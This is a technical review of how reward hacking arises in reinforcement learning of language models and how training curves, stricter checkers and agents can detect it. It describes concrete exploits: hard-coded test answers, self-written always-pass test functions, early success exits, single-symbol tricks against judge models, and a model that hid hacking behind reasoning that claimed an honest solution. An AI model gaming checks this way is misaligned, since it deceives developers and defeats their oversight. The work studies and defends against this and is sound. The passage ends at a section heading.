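Suppose the reward is 1 or 0, and a fraction p of the group earns a 1. The mean reward is then p, with successes 1 − p above it and failures p below it, so the variance is p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p). Dividing these differences from the mean by the standard deviation, √(p(1 − p)), gives each success an advantage of √((1 − p)/p) and each failure −√(p/(1 − p)), as *When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) also derives. The advantages of the Gp successes sum to G√(p(1 − p)) and those of the G(1 − p) failures sum to −G√(p(1 − p)), so the total absolute advantage is 2G√(p(1 − p)).

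For a group of 64 rollouts, the numbers are:

| | p = 1/64 | p = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| Successes in the group | 1 | 32 |
| Variance of the reward | 0.015 | 0.25 |
| Advantage of each success | +7.94 | +1 |
| Advantage of each failure | −0.13 | −1 |
| Total absolute advantage | 15.9 | 64 |
| The same total without dividing by the standard deviation | 2.0 | 32 |

If only one of 64 rollouts succeeds, it gets an advantage of almost 8, whether it is an honest solution or a hack. At this success rate (p = 1/64), the reward variance is about a sixteenth of its maximum, but the total magnitude of the advantages is about a quarter of its maximum, because dividing by the standard deviation amplifies rare successes.

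Some training software doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Prime Intellect's software documentation, *bring your own algorithms*, lists this as the default. Rewards of 1, 1 and 0 then give advantages of 1/3, 1/3 and −2/3, and the total of the absolute values becomes 2Gp(1 − p), which is proportional to the variance of the rewards. *SPPO* (2026) divides by the sample standard deviation rather than the population one, which shrinks every advantage in a group of 64 by less than 1%.

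The advantages in a group add up to zero. Many versions of the GRPO loss multiply each advantage by the ratio of the rollout's new probability to its old one, and this ratio is 1 at the start of every update. If every rollout has equal weight, the loss is therefore exactly zero at that point, whether the policy succeeds on 1% of its attempts or 99%.

If all G rollouts in a group earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from them. *Goldilocks RL* (Mahrooghi, Lotfi and Abbe, 2026) gives the probability of this as p^G + (1 − p)^G, where p is now the policy's underlying chance of success. If the policy succeeds once in 64 attempts on average, 78% of groups of 16 contain no success, compared with 36% of groups of 64. Rare hacks also turn up sooner in larger groups, for the same reason. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026), a study of how to forecast reward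 hacking, found that more rollouts per prompt can make hacking dominant earlier in training.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) proves that, under mild assumptions, GRPO training ends with a model that is more likely to succeed than the one it started from. The proof defines success as earning a reward of 1, so the result also covers reward hacks.

### The nearest counterpart of each signal

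| Signal in supervised training | Nearest counterpart | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Loss trajectory | Average reward of a prompt's rollouts over training | Ordinary logs |
| Forgetting event | Drop in a prompt's solve rate between checkpoints | Many rollouts per checkpoint and a reliable check |
| Variance of gradients | Reward variance within a group, or differences between the gradients of single rollouts | Logs for the variance, extra computation for the gradients |
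| Consistency score | Success with the loophole compared with success without it | A second, stricter check |

**Reward in place of loss.** A prompt's reward curve shows when the policy began to pass the checker, which may accept wrong solutions. *Arctic-SWE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 17,861 programming tasks whose tests rejected the original faulty code and accepted the official fix. On 5,351 of them, almost a third, a plausible but wrong fix still earned full reward, so the reward could reach its maximum without a single correct solution. When Liu and colleagues strengthened weak tests, the policy appeared to master fewer training tasks but did better on new ones, so a run with a lower reward curve can still produce a better policy.

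**Lost solve rate replaces forgetting.** In *Temporal Sampling for Forgotten Reasoning in LLMs*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained three language models on mathematics problems with GRPO and tested eight checkpoints of each. At the end of training, Qwen2.5-7B solved 39.7% of a set of olympiad problems, but 58.7% were solved by at least one checkpoint. The difference, 19.0%, is the lost solve rate, the share of problems that the model solved at some point but got wrong at the end. Across the three models and three benchmarks, it ranged from 6.4% to 45.5%.

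Much of this may be chance, because Li, Xu and colleagues took only one answer from each checkpoint. The highest "forgotten" shares came from GPQA, a multiple-choice test with four options. A model that guessed independently at all eight checkpoints would get 90% of the questions right at least once but only 25% right at the end, so 65% would count as "forgotten". Solve rates estimated from many rollouts are more reliable, but 16 rollouts are still few. If a policy's true solve rate stays at 50%, estimates from two checkpoints will typically differ by about 18 percentage points.

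A real loss also has many possible causes. Liu and colleagues derive a formula for where a policy levels off when it keeps losing some of the tasks it has learned. If in each pass it learns 9% of the tasks it cannot solve and loses 1% of those it can, it levels off at 90%. To test for such losses, they trained a model repeatedly on only 160 tasks. With one widely used recipe, it rose to about 70% and collapsed by the eleventh pass. With stricter formatting checks and closer agreement between the software that generates rollouts and the software that trains on them, it reached 95.8%. One cause of the instability was a flawed reward that gave credit for malformed commands because other software had silently repaired them, but the other causes were unrelated to hacking.

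Hacking can also hide forgetting in the log, because the reward stays at 1 when the policy replaces an honest solution with a hack. Measuring this signal therefore requires a check that the policy cannot exploit.

**Variance between rollouts in place of variance of gradients.** VoG measures how much one image's gradients vary across checkpoints, while the reward variance within a group measures how much rewards vary across rollouts from a single checkpoint. Both measure unsettled behavior, but they are only loosely similar. For a binary reward, the variance is p(1 − p), so it contains no information beyond the success rate p. The gradients of individual rollouts contain much more information, and some proposed detectors look for signs of a hack in them.

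**Consistency becomes success with and without the loophole.** The C-score measures how well a model predicts an example left out of its training data. In reinforcement learning, one can instead remove the loophole and check whether the same rollout still succeeds. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) does this with puzzles about trains. The policy has to find a rule such as "a train goes east if it has a red car", but it can cheat by listing the answers, such as "train 0 goes east, train 1 goes west". The ordinary checker accepts both. The stricter one renames all the trains and cars, so the list fails because it depends on the original names, while the rule still works.

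Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter model, one with each checker. In the run with the ordinary checker, the rewards from the two checks rose together until about step 250 and then separated, reaching a gap of about 3.5 points out of a possible 10 by step 500. In the run with the stricter checker, the gap stayed close to zero throughout. The separation is direct evidence that the first policy had learned a shortcut, and of when it did so. This does not conflict with the argument about two worlds with the same training data, because the stricter check adds information about which solutions the designers want. The designers had to know that names should not matter, but not how the policy would exploit names.

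Other work has recorded similar gaps. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) describes runs in which a small language model checked mathematical answers and GPT-4o, a stronger model, rescored a sample of 1,000 at every checkpoint. The policy learned to fool the small checker with a single symbol, such as an opening brace, or with long stretches of gibberish. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* tracked the difference between a secure and an insecure checker on programming tasks. The policies learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for exploits, so a run can end before a policy learns to use an available loophole.

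### Exploits that work on every prompt, and exploits that fit one

Deng and colleagues built two loopholes into programming problems. In one, the prompt mentions a function that will test the solution but does not show it, so the policy can write its own version that always passes, using the same few lines on every problem. In the other, the prompt shows example tests, and the policy can hard-code their answers, which are useless on any other problem. One such program returned 580986 for a five-by-five grid, gave two other memorized values, and returned 0 for everything else.

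Rewriting the tests is a shortcut, like relying on the background in Waterbirds. The same behavior earns reward on many prompts, so the gradients from those prompts should reinforce each other, as the gradients for the shared feature did in Chatterjee and Zielinski's example. The supervised evidence on shortcuts suggests that a policy will learn such an exploit quickly, rarely forget it and use it on prompts it has never seen. If an exploit requires a separate wrong answer for every prompt, it resembles a set of mislabeled pictures, and the evidence on memorization suggests that the policy will learn it slowly and that the exploit will fail on new prompts.

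Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, tested this difference using 64 multiplication problems and a transformer with about 100,000 parameters. For every problem, the checker accepted the right answer and one wrong one. They varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer while keeping the number of checker errors constant. Before reinforcement learning, the wrong answers made up 12.8% of the model's accepted output. Afterwards, they made up 2.5% when every problem had its own wrong answer, and 16.0% on average when all 64 shared one.

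The 16.0% average is unreliable because the ten runs ended anywhere from 2% to 56%. The contrast was clear with GRPO and groups of eight rollouts, where the share fell by 10 percentage points when the wrong answers were all different and rose by 66 points when they were the same. At very high learning rates, even wrong answers that were all different became more common.

This happened because all the problems used the same parameters. Training on a problem that accepted a wrong answer made that answer more likely on the others, and training on a problem that rejected it made it less likely. When Li, Pandey and Chen gave every problem its own copy of the network, the number of problems that accepted the same wrong answer made almost no difference.

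Before reinforcement learning began, they also measured how well the gradients for the accepted wrong answers agreed across problems. The average cosine similarity was 0.02 when the wrong answers were all different, 0.29 when they were the same, and 0.03 for the right answers. An honest skill that helps on many problems should also produce gradients that agree, so high agreement alone may not be a signature of a hack. The gradients for the right answers may have agreed so little here because products such as 24 and 63 have little in common as strings of digits.

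Even without a detector, the finding can help decide which checker errors to repair. Li, Pandey and Chen compared two repairs to a checker that had both kinds of error. One removed the shared wrong answer from all 64 problems, and the other removed the 64 separate wrong answers. After training, true accuracy was 98.7% with the first repair and 90.9% with the second. Tripling the learning rate widened the difference to 38 percentage points. The checker's reward was at least 0.973 in every case, so the reward curves would not have shown which repair was worse.

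Hard-coding looks like memorization, but the habit behind it works on any problem with visible tests, as with the prime-number program. Deng and colleagues fitted a simulator to recorded runs and found that rewarding a hard-coded program on one problem made hard-coding more likely on others. At first, clear hard-coding was much rarer than ordinary wrong programs that happened to pass the examples, but it eventually dominated. The lists of trains going east are similar. The evidence on shortcuts therefore also applies to hard-coding when the policy can read the answers in its prompt, and the evidence on memorization applies only when it has to store them in its parameters.

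### A planted keyword

Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) reports small experiments in which the experimenters could recognise every hack with certainty. The company trained Llama 3.2 1B, a small open language model, for 100 steps of 128 rollouts each. Most prompts asked for a short text that followed rules, such as using exactly five sentences and no commas. The reward was (1 − w) × visible + w × hidden. The visible part measured how well the text followed the rules. The hidden part, which no prompt mentioned, was 1 if the text contained a certain word, such as "silver".

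In one experiment, the model wrote stories about an ancient forest, and each run rewarded a different word. The table gives the number of steps until half of the stories contained it:

| Word | Share of stories before training | Steps to 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | 0.16% | More than 100 (47.7% at step 100) |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
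| Whisper | 83.59% | 0 |

Even "Tuesday", which appeared in about one story in 600, was on course to become dominant. Prime Intellect concludes that training can amplify any hack, however rare, but that rarer hacks take longer. This holds if the policy writes the hack at least occasionally during the run. At a rate of 0.16%, "Tuesday" appears in a batch of 128 stories about once every five steps, and steps where it doesn't appear cannot reinforce it. "Midnight", at 1 in 64, appears about twice per batch.

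Prime Intellect also estimates that above a rate of 1%, each doubling of the rate saves three to five steps, but this estimate is based on only three words. The rates for the rarest words are also uncertain. They correspond to one, two and three occurrences in 640 stories, so the difference between "Tuesday" and "copper" may come from a single story.

Another experiment kept the prompt and the hidden word the same and changed how the visible reward was calculated:

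| Visible reward | Its course during training | Steps until half the texts contained the word |
|---|---|---|
| 1 only if the text passes every check | Stuck near 0 | 38 |
| Easiest check only | 1.0 from the start | 47 |
| 1 if the text passes any check | 1.0 from the start | 51 |
| Average of all checks | Rose from 0.67 to 0.95 | 58 |
| Average of seven checks | Rose from 0.72 to 0.9 | 77 |

The model adopted the hidden word, "silver", fastest when it could not improve its visible reward, either because the task was too hard or because the reward was already at its maximum. Forbidding the letter "v" did not prevent the hack. The rule limited how much visible reward the model could earn, and the model began using "silver".

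Telling the model not to write about metals also backfired. It adopted "silver" after 41 steps, compared with 64 without the instruction. If that 64-step run had the same setup as the 58-step run in the table, chance alone can shift the result by six steps, so the difference between 47 and 51 means little.

Prime Intellect explains the effect of difficulty as competition for a limited learning signal. This explanation depends partly on the algorithm. If the training method divides by the standard deviation, variation in the visible reward reduces the advantage a rollout gets for containing the word. Without the division, which is the documented default in Prime Intellect's software, the word adds w(1 − p) to the advantage however much the visible reward varies. Any competition must then come from somewhere else, such as an optimizer that rescales its steps. Prime Intellect does not state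 whether these runs used the division.

### Is the peak in variance a sign of hacking?

Prime Intellect also measured the variance of the hidden reward within groups. It was near zero at first, rose steeply for about 20 steps as the word spread, and fell back to zero once nearly every text contained the word. In every run with hacking, the variance peaked within two steps of "liftoff", which Prime Intellect defined as the point where the share of texts with the word passes one half and stays above it. The share at the peak was between 0.34 and 0.58. Any binary reward would be expected to show this pattern, because its variance is p(1 − p), which is largest at one half and reaches about 90% of its maximum at 0.34 and 97% at 0.58. Prime Intellect notes that the mathematics of advantages implies the peak.

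Learning without hacking would produce the same peak in variance. If the model gradually learned to write exactly five sentences, going from 10% of its texts to 90%, the variance of that check would rise from 0.09 to 0.25 and fall back to 0.09. Mahrooghi and colleagues deliberately seek high variance. They train a second network to predict which mathematics questions will have the most variable rewards, then train the policy on those questions because it can learn most from them. With this selection, Qwen2.5-7B reached the accuracy of ordinary GRPO in 49% fewer steps. A developer who removed high-variance questions because they suspected hacking would lose some of the most useful ones.

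If the variance within groups peaks when the overall share is near one half, the word spread through the different prompts at about the same time, as one would expect of a single rule. The definition does not guarantee such a peak. If half of the prompts always produced the word and the other half never did, the overall share would be one half, but the variance within every group would be zero. A legitimate rule, such as avoiding commas, could spread in the same way as a shortcut.

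In a real run, the hidden reward would not be available separately. Suppose a policy solves 50% of its tasks honestly, and later solves 30% honestly and hacks another 20%. The success rate is 50% and the variance is 0.25 in both cases. Hacks could replace all the honest solutions without changing either number. To calculate the variance of the hacks alone, a developer would first have to label which rollouts are hacks. The share of hacks, p, would then be a simpler warning, and the variance, p(1 − p), would add little because it almost equals p when p is small.

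One side effect in the forest stories was visible without access to the hidden reward. When Prime Intellect rewarded "Tuesday", the frequencies of nine other words it was tracking changed by more than five percentage points. "Iron", for example, rose by 20 points, because the model had switched from fairy tales to adventure stories to fit "Tuesday" in. Rewarding "copper" changed almost nothing else, since a copper key fits easily into a story about a forest. A shift in vocabulary may therefore reveal a hack that fits the task badly, but tracking vocabulary would miss a hack that fits as easily as "copper" did.

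## When reward hacking begins, and whether the training curves show it

Prime Intellect could identify the step at which its keyword took over because it had planted the keyword and could count its occurrences. Developers of ordinary runs have no such count and mostly watch the reward. To learn how the reward curve behaves when hacking begins, researchers also record a more trustworthy score that they don't use in training.

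### Proxy and true reward over a run

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied reward models, which are networks trained to predict which of two responses people prefer. Because human judgments are expensive, they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They trained smaller proxy models on comparisons labeled by the gold model, then trained a policy to increase a proxy's score. The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

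They described the gold score as a function of how far the policy had moved from its starting point. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much the policy's distribution of responses differs from the original one. If d is the square root of this divergence, the gold score during reinforcement learning is approximately

R(d) = d(α − β log d),

where α and β depend on the proxy model. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at d = e^(α/β − 1), and the whole improvement is gone at d = e^(α/β). The policy therefore does best at about 37% (1/e) of the distance at which it is back where it started.

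Developers can compute the KL divergence at any step without a true reward, and in these runs it rose steadily. But it does not show where the gold score peaks, because locating the peak requires α and β, which Gao and colleagues needed gold scores to find. The peak also depends on the method, and came at a much smaller divergence when they left the policy unchanged and picked the response the proxy scored highest from many. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) studies how the peak depends on the number of human comparisons used to train the proxy, with the aim of choosing a divergence limit that suits the amount of data.

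Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, built nine flawed rewards for simulated traffic, an epidemic, an Atari game and insulin dosing. The true reward fell in five cases, and in four of these it fell abruptly once the policy network passed a certain size. In one case, the policy controlled some cars on a highway and earned reward for high average speed, although the designers wanted short journeys. Small networks merged their cars into the traffic, but larger ones stopped them on the ramp, which let the other cars drive faster.

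Pan and colleagues warned that such jumps come with little notice, but they were comparing separately trained policies of different sizes, so the jumps are not evidence that hacking appears abruptly within one run. Their only curve over training steps is from the Atari game, where the true reward first rose with the proxy and then declined.

The gap between the two rewards grew even wider in recent GRPO runs. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), the policy already hacked in 56.2% of its responses before reinforcement learning. During training, the share of responses that the checker accepted rose from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share that were correct fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. All five random seeds showed the same pattern. A run that learned to solve its tasks without hacking could have had the same acceptance curve.

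### Biases planted in a judge

Many tasks, such as giving medical advice, have no tests to run, so developers use another language model as a judge. The judge scores each response against a rubric, a list of criteria, and the model being trained, called the policy, may learn to exploit the judge's biases. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built an environment called CHERRL to measure when this exploitation begins. One judge scored each response against the rubric, which gave the clean reward. A second judge checked only for one planted feature and added a bonus of 0.5 if it was present. They trained the policy, Qwen3-4B, with GRPO on the sum of the clean reward and the bonus.

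They planted four biases: favoured words, a polite or reassuring tone, self-praise, and a rigid three-part format. They paired each bias with two sets of tasks, VerInstruct (following instructions) and HealthBench (medical questions), making eight runs.

Wang and colleagues defined the onset of reward hacking as the first step at which two smoothed measurements had both reached their thresholds. The first was the average gap between the proxy and the clean reward, with a threshold of 0.08, 0.10 or 0.12. Each response earns either the full bonus or nothing, so a gap of 0.10 means that one response in five earns the bonus. The second measurement was the share of top-scoring responses that contained the planted feature, with a threshold of 15%, 20%, 25% or 30%. They computed the onset for all 12 combinations of thresholds, took the most common step, and reported the range from the earliest to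 the latest.

Six of the eight runs hacked:

| Tasks and planted bias | Onset (step) | Range over the 12 definitions | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, tone | 68 | 68–79 | 1.02 |
| HealthBench, favoured words | 91 | 91–95 | 0.91 |
| VerInstruct, favoured words | 116 | 115–161 | 1.09 |
| VerInstruct, format | 301 | 301–443 | 0.86 |
| HealthBench, self-praise | 460 | 460–466 | 0.57 |
| VerInstruct, self-praise | 478 | 478–492 | 0.53 |

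In these runs, the proxy reward kept rising after reward hacking began, while the clean reward levelled off or fell. Performance also suffered on separate tests. Training on HealthBench without a planted bias raised the model's score on that benchmark from 42.8 to 47.4, but training with the self-praise bias lowered it to 36.1.

The two runs without hacking were tone on VerInstruct and format on HealthBench. Wang and colleagues suspect that the policy rarely produced these features on those tasks, so it had few chances to receive the bonus. This would fit Prime Intellect's finding that rarer keywords take longer to spread.

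### Why some biases took longer to find

The odds ratio in the table measures whether the planted feature tends to occur in good responses. Wang and colleagues calculated it from the first 60 steps of training by dividing the odds of finding the feature in a good response (a clean score above 0.5) by the odds of finding it in any other response. The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1 − p), so if 20% of good responses and 10% of the others end with "feel free to ask", the odds are 0.25 and about 0.11, and the odds ratio is 2.25. A ratio of 1 means that the feature is equally common in both groups.

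Hacking tended to begin earlier when the ratio was higher. Training reinforces everything in a successful response, including phrases that didn't contribute to its success. Learning to give better answers therefore doesn't make a feature that accompanies good answers less common, and may make it more common. Self-praise was more common in poor answers, so learning to give better answers tended to make it rarer, and hacking had to overcome that tendency.

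The evidence for this is suggestive but thin. The rank correlation between odds ratio and onset is −0.83, but there are only six pairs. If odds ratio and onset were unrelated, a correlation at least this strong in either direction would still occur about 6% of the time. The ratios are also imprecise. For the format bias on VerInstruct, the ratio was 1.01 over the first 30 steps and 0.86 over the first 60. The tone run reached its onset at step 68, so its 60-step window may already include the beginning of the hack.

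A developer could not use the odds ratio as a warning sign, because computing it requires the clean reward and knowing which bias to look for. The result suggests that the earliest hacks may be the hardest to notice, because if a phrase tends to appear in good answers, its first increase may be a by-product of real improvement.

Once hacking had begun, how fast it grew depended mainly on how easily the policy could produce the feature. When Wang and colleagues asked Qwen3-4B directly for each feature, it produced favoured words in 100% of attempts, the tone in 98.7%, self-praise in 95% and the format in 66%. The hack's share grew from 20% to 60% in 18 steps with favoured words on HealthBench, but took 140 steps to grow from 20% to 30% with the format.

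The size of the bonus had more effect on when hacking began. Raising it from 0.3 to 1.0 moved the onset for favoured words on HealthBench from step 133 to step 70, but the format hack still took about 140 steps to make the same ten-point increase. Reward hacking therefore has no typical curve, even within one environment and one model. It may take over in a few steps or grow so gradually that the choice of threshold moves the measured onset by 142 steps.

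### Finding the onset by comparing rollouts

Wang and colleagues also tested whether a detector could find the onset without the clean reward. They built an agent, a language model with tools for reading files and running calculations, and gave it the prompts, responses, rubrics and proxy scores from every step. It typically worked as follows:

1. Compare responses from early, middle and late in training, and look for something that has changed.
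2. Form a hypothesis, such as "responses increasingly end with 'feel free to ask'".
3. Count how often the feature occurs at a range of steps, particularly in high-scoring responses.
4. Narrow the search to the steps where it begins to rise, and report one of them.

The better of the agent's two versions located all six onsets, with errors totalling 120 steps. The format run accounted for 82 of these, although the agent's answer, step 383, was within the range of 301 to 443. Counting only the distance outside each range, the errors totalled 11 steps. General-purpose coding agents with the same files also noticed hacking in all six runs but dated it less accurately, with total errors of 198 to 420 steps.

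Fixed monitors did much worse, even though they used the same language model as the better agent and also saw the policy's reasoning, which the agent did not. They read three responses from each of 16 evenly spaced steps and judged each step separately. They missed all three HealthBench runs. When they were also shown the proxy score, they missed the same three runs, and their total error on the others rose from 217 steps to 300.

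A single response that ends with "feel free to ask" is normal, so the hack becomes visible only when nearly every response ends that way. But the agent also used about 1.7 million tokens per run, compared with 0.1 million for the monitors, so some of its advantage may come from reading more. The choice of steps matters too. A preliminary version with a different model compared only the first and last checkpoints of a run whose hack began at step 116. It correctly recognized the hack but dated it to step 631.

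The agent searched a complete training run for the point where a hack began. This is easier than detecting a hack during training, because the agent could see late responses in which the hack was obvious. Developers could run the same search every few dozen steps during training, but Wang and colleagues did not test how early it would detect a hack.

They also tested the detectors only on the six runs that hacked, so the false-alarm rate is unknown. Testing them on the two runs that never hacked would have been a useful start toward measuring it. An agent that looks for changes in style will find some in any successful run, since training is supposed to change the responses. The agent's explanations of the hacks were less reliable than its estimates of when they began. In the HealthBench tone run, for example, it attributed the hack to padding with comments about the answer, although the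 planted preference was for polite closings.

### Forecasting the onset before training

Deng and colleagues tried to predict the onset of reward hacking before a run begins. They recorded 325 training runs on programming problems, with more than 19 million rollouts, and defined the onset as the first step at which at least half of the rollouts hack. CHERRL put the onset at about a fifth, a much earlier stage, so the step numbers from the two studies are not comparable.

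Their simulator, SimHack, leaves out the network itself. For each problem it stores only the probabilities that the policy will solve it, hack it or do something else:

1. Estimate these probabilities from rollouts of the policy before training.
2. At each simulated step, draw random outcomes for the problems that the training plan schedules.
3. Give each outcome an advantage like that in GRPO, and adjust the probabilities on all the problems. How strongly a rewarded hack on one problem encourages hacking on another is something the simulator has learned from real runs.
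4. Repeat to the end of training and note the onset. Many repetitions give a distribution of onsets.

Deng and colleagues fitted the simulator to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model. They then predicted the onset for a 4-billion-parameter model under eight training plans that differed in learning rate, rollouts per problem or the order of the problems. The predicted median onset was off by 11.3% on average, and the rank correlation between predicted and actual medians was 0.85.

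The median of five real training runs of the larger model under each plan predicted five further runs less accurately than the simulator did, with an average error of 23.5% and a rank correlation of 0.67. Five runs are a small sample when the onset varies so much by chance, whereas the simulator can produce a hundred with little compute. Both methods had zero error for one plan, probably because the runs never reached the threshold and were all assigned the final step as their onset. Without that plan, the simulator's average error is 12.9%, still about half that of the five real runs.

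Deng and colleagues also used the simulator to choose the order of the training problems. They designed new orders, selected four that did well in simulation, and tested them in real training. On average, hacking began 96.6% later with these orders than with four simpler ones, so the policy could train for almost twice as long. It also solved slightly more problems honestly before hacking began.

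Ordering problems from easy to difficult, one of the simpler orders, led to hacking sooner than many other orders did. Deng and colleagues suggest that honest solutions become rare once only difficult problems remain, so few compete with the hack. Similarly, Prime Intellect found that the keyword spread fastest when the model could not improve its visible reward.

SimHack cannot find unknown hacks, because it needs a label for every rollout in the reference runs. Deng and colleagues could provide these labels because they had built the loopholes and had complete tests for each problem. The simulator also learns separate parameters for each problem, so it works only for training plans that use the same pool of problems. Within these limits, it can help a developer who has found a loophole, cannot close it, and wants to postpone its effects.

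The hacking curves depend on how a hack is defined, and they would shift under other reasonable definitions. In the environment where the policy could write its own test function, a correct solution still counted as a hack if it came with a function that would accept wrong answers. In the hard-coding environment, a program counted as a hack only if it passed the visible examples and failed every hidden test.

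### Why the starting rate is not enough

Deng and colleagues found that policies that hacked more often before training did not necessarily reach the onset sooner. This need not conflict with Prime Intellect's keyword experiments, which kept nearly everything except the keyword the same. When the model, the order of problems or the learning rate also changes, the starting rate is only one of several influences on when the onset occurs.

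A measured rate of nearly zero can also hide large differences. *Countdown-Code* (2026) first fine-tuned models on about 15,600 examples, 1.2% of which demonstrated reward hacking. It then trained them by reinforcement learning on a proxy reward and recorded the true reward only for evaluation. All the models began reinforcement learning with a hacking rate close to zero, and all learned to exploit the proxy within 100 steps. For Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B, the rate peaked at 80–90% during training.

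Without the contaminated fine-tuning, most models of the same kinds did not show a strong tendency to hack. The share of contaminated examples affected both when hacking began and how far it spread. A developer who tested the fine-tuned models just before reinforcement learning would have seen almost no hacking and might have expected little later, so the fine-tuning data was a better warning than the test.

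### Larger models and production environments

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied reward hacking in the company's production coding environments. They told models about several hacks, either in the prompt or through invented documents added to the training data, and then trained them with reinforcement learning. Models that learned to hack also behaved badly in unrelated tests.

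Outsiders cannot rerun that experiment, because the environments and the models are not public. Golechha, Black and Bloom, in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (2026), reproduced it at the UK AI Security Institute with four open models of 7 to 120 billion parameters. The tasks were difficult programming problems with three loopholes, one of which let a program exit with a success code before the tests ran.

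Whether the models hacked depended on how they had learned about the loopholes. When the prompt described the hacks but told the model not to use them, all four models learned to hack in most settings tried. When the models learned about the hacks only from about 70,000 invented documents, both Olmo models hacked in both of their runs, but neither GPT-OSS model did. When Golechha and colleagues accidentally combined the documents with the prompt, all four hacked.

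Hacking did not always increase steadily. One run of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo model learned to hack and then lost the ability. In several long runs, the reward collapsed to near zero, and the model later learned to hack again, more robustly than before. Golechha and colleagues cannot explain the collapse and say it may be a fault in the training process. It still shows that forgetting does not reliably distinguish shortcuts from memorization. A policy can lose a hack that works on every problem, even though the image experiments would suggest that such a widely shared rule is hard to forget.

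EleutherAI, by contrast, had trouble getting its Qwen 3 models to hack at all. The gap between the insecure and secure checkers' scores grew about five times more slowly than the reward. The insecure checker had too few tests, so much of that gap came from genuine attempts that had bugs rather than from deliberate exploitation.

EleutherAI then fine-tuned models on examples of some exploits and tested them on others. Without being asked to hack, GPT-OSS 20B used the new exploits in about 25% of cases, and Qwen 3 32B in fewer than 5%. In the British experiments, however, the GPT-OSS models were the ones that failed to learn hacking from documents, so a model's tendency to hack in one setup seems to be a poor guide to its behaviour in another.

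For commercial models, the public evidence is mostly descriptions, without hacking rates for each training step. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company discarded three days of reinforcement learning on Claude Mythos Preview in February 2026. Staff had noticed the model writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. The model had also learned to earn a reward for honesty by adding many disclaimers. Anthropic returned to a checkpoint from before the behaviour began and changed the training environments.

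The notes to an absent reviewer had spread to tasks where they served no purpose, and learning to program honestly would not produce them. The policy was applying a rule far beyond the examples it was learned from, which also makes a shortcut hard to detect with consistency scores. Here, that breadth helped to expose the hack, but only because people were reading the outputs and knew what belonged in them.

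In an earlier case, Anthropic did not detect Claude Sonnet 3.7's tendency to hack until late in training. Even with later monitoring tools, human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in use. During a month-long freeze in April 2026, Anthropic flagged more than 10% of its production environments for problems that included hacking, broken tasks and configuration errors. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues consider hacking very hard to eliminate from large reinforcement learning runs and expect eliminating it to become harder as models improve.

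### Reasoning about the reward

When models write out their reasoning, researchers can also plot how often they mention tests, graders or rewards during training. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) tracks this over part of the training of o3, a reasoning model. The model increasingly considered how its answers might be graded, and in some tests it began to search its environment for the grader. In alignment evaluations, the share of responses in which it said it was probably in such an evaluation rose from 2% to 20.6%. But the rate of successful reward hacking that OpenAI observed in the training environments stayed very low throughout.

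Golechha and colleagues counted hacking-related terms in their models' reasoning, and in some runs the count rose along with the hacking. In others, the 32-billion-parameter Olmo model hacked without mentioning it. Its reasoning described an attempt to solve the problem properly, but its program used the loophole. This happened more often when training included a stronger penalty for moving away from the original policy, though the comparison rests on only a few runs.

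An increase in reasoning about graders is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for hacking. It may still be worth investigating, since a model that looks for the grader is more likely to find a flaw in it, but a developer would have to read what the model did next to tell whether it had hacked.

### Which curves separate hacking from honest progress

The curves differ in whether they respond to hacking specifically and in what a developer needs to draw them:

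| Curve | When hacking spreads | When honest skill grows | Needs a true reward? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy reward | Rises | Rises | No |
| KL divergence from the starting policy | Rises | Rises | No, but locating the peak does |
| Mentions of graders in the reasoning | Rises or stays low | May also rise | No |
| Frequency of a phrase or format | Often rises | May also rise | No, but someone must judge the change |
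| True reward | Usually levels off or falls | Rises | Yes |
| Gap between proxy and true reward | Widens | Changes little | Yes |
| Share of rollouts labeled as hacks | Rises | Stays low | Needs a stricter check or a known hack |

How fast the proxy reward rises is at best a weak clue to reward hacking. If the shares reported for CHERRL's hacks applied to all responses and the clean reward stayed level, the favoured words on HealthBench would have added about 0.2 to the average reward in 18 steps, which a developer might notice. The format hack would have added 0.05 in 140 steps, which would look like ordinary learning. The reward can also rise steeply when a policy suddenly discovers a better legitimate method.

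The true reward is clearer but can mislead on its own. It may level off because the policy has reached the limit of its ability, and it may keep rising while hacking spreads on other problems. The gap between the two rewards avoids both difficulties, since the rewards rise together during honest progress and level off together at an honest plateau. However, the gap also includes every error of the checker, such as the buggy programs in EleutherAI's runs, and it stays near zero if a hack fools the stricter check too.

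The gap between the reward and a stricter check is most useful when the check is too slow or expensive to run on every rollout, as with long hidden tests or human review. Otherwise, developers would normally use the stricter check as the reward. Checking a random sample may be enough. If 20% of rollouts are hacks, a sample of 20 has a 99% chance of including at least one. If only 1% are hacks, the chance is 18%, but it rises to 87% for 200 rollouts collected over several steps. A reliable check on a small sample could therefore reveal a hack well before it dominates training, even if the reward curve looks normal.

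## Detectors that read gradients and internal states during reinforcement learning

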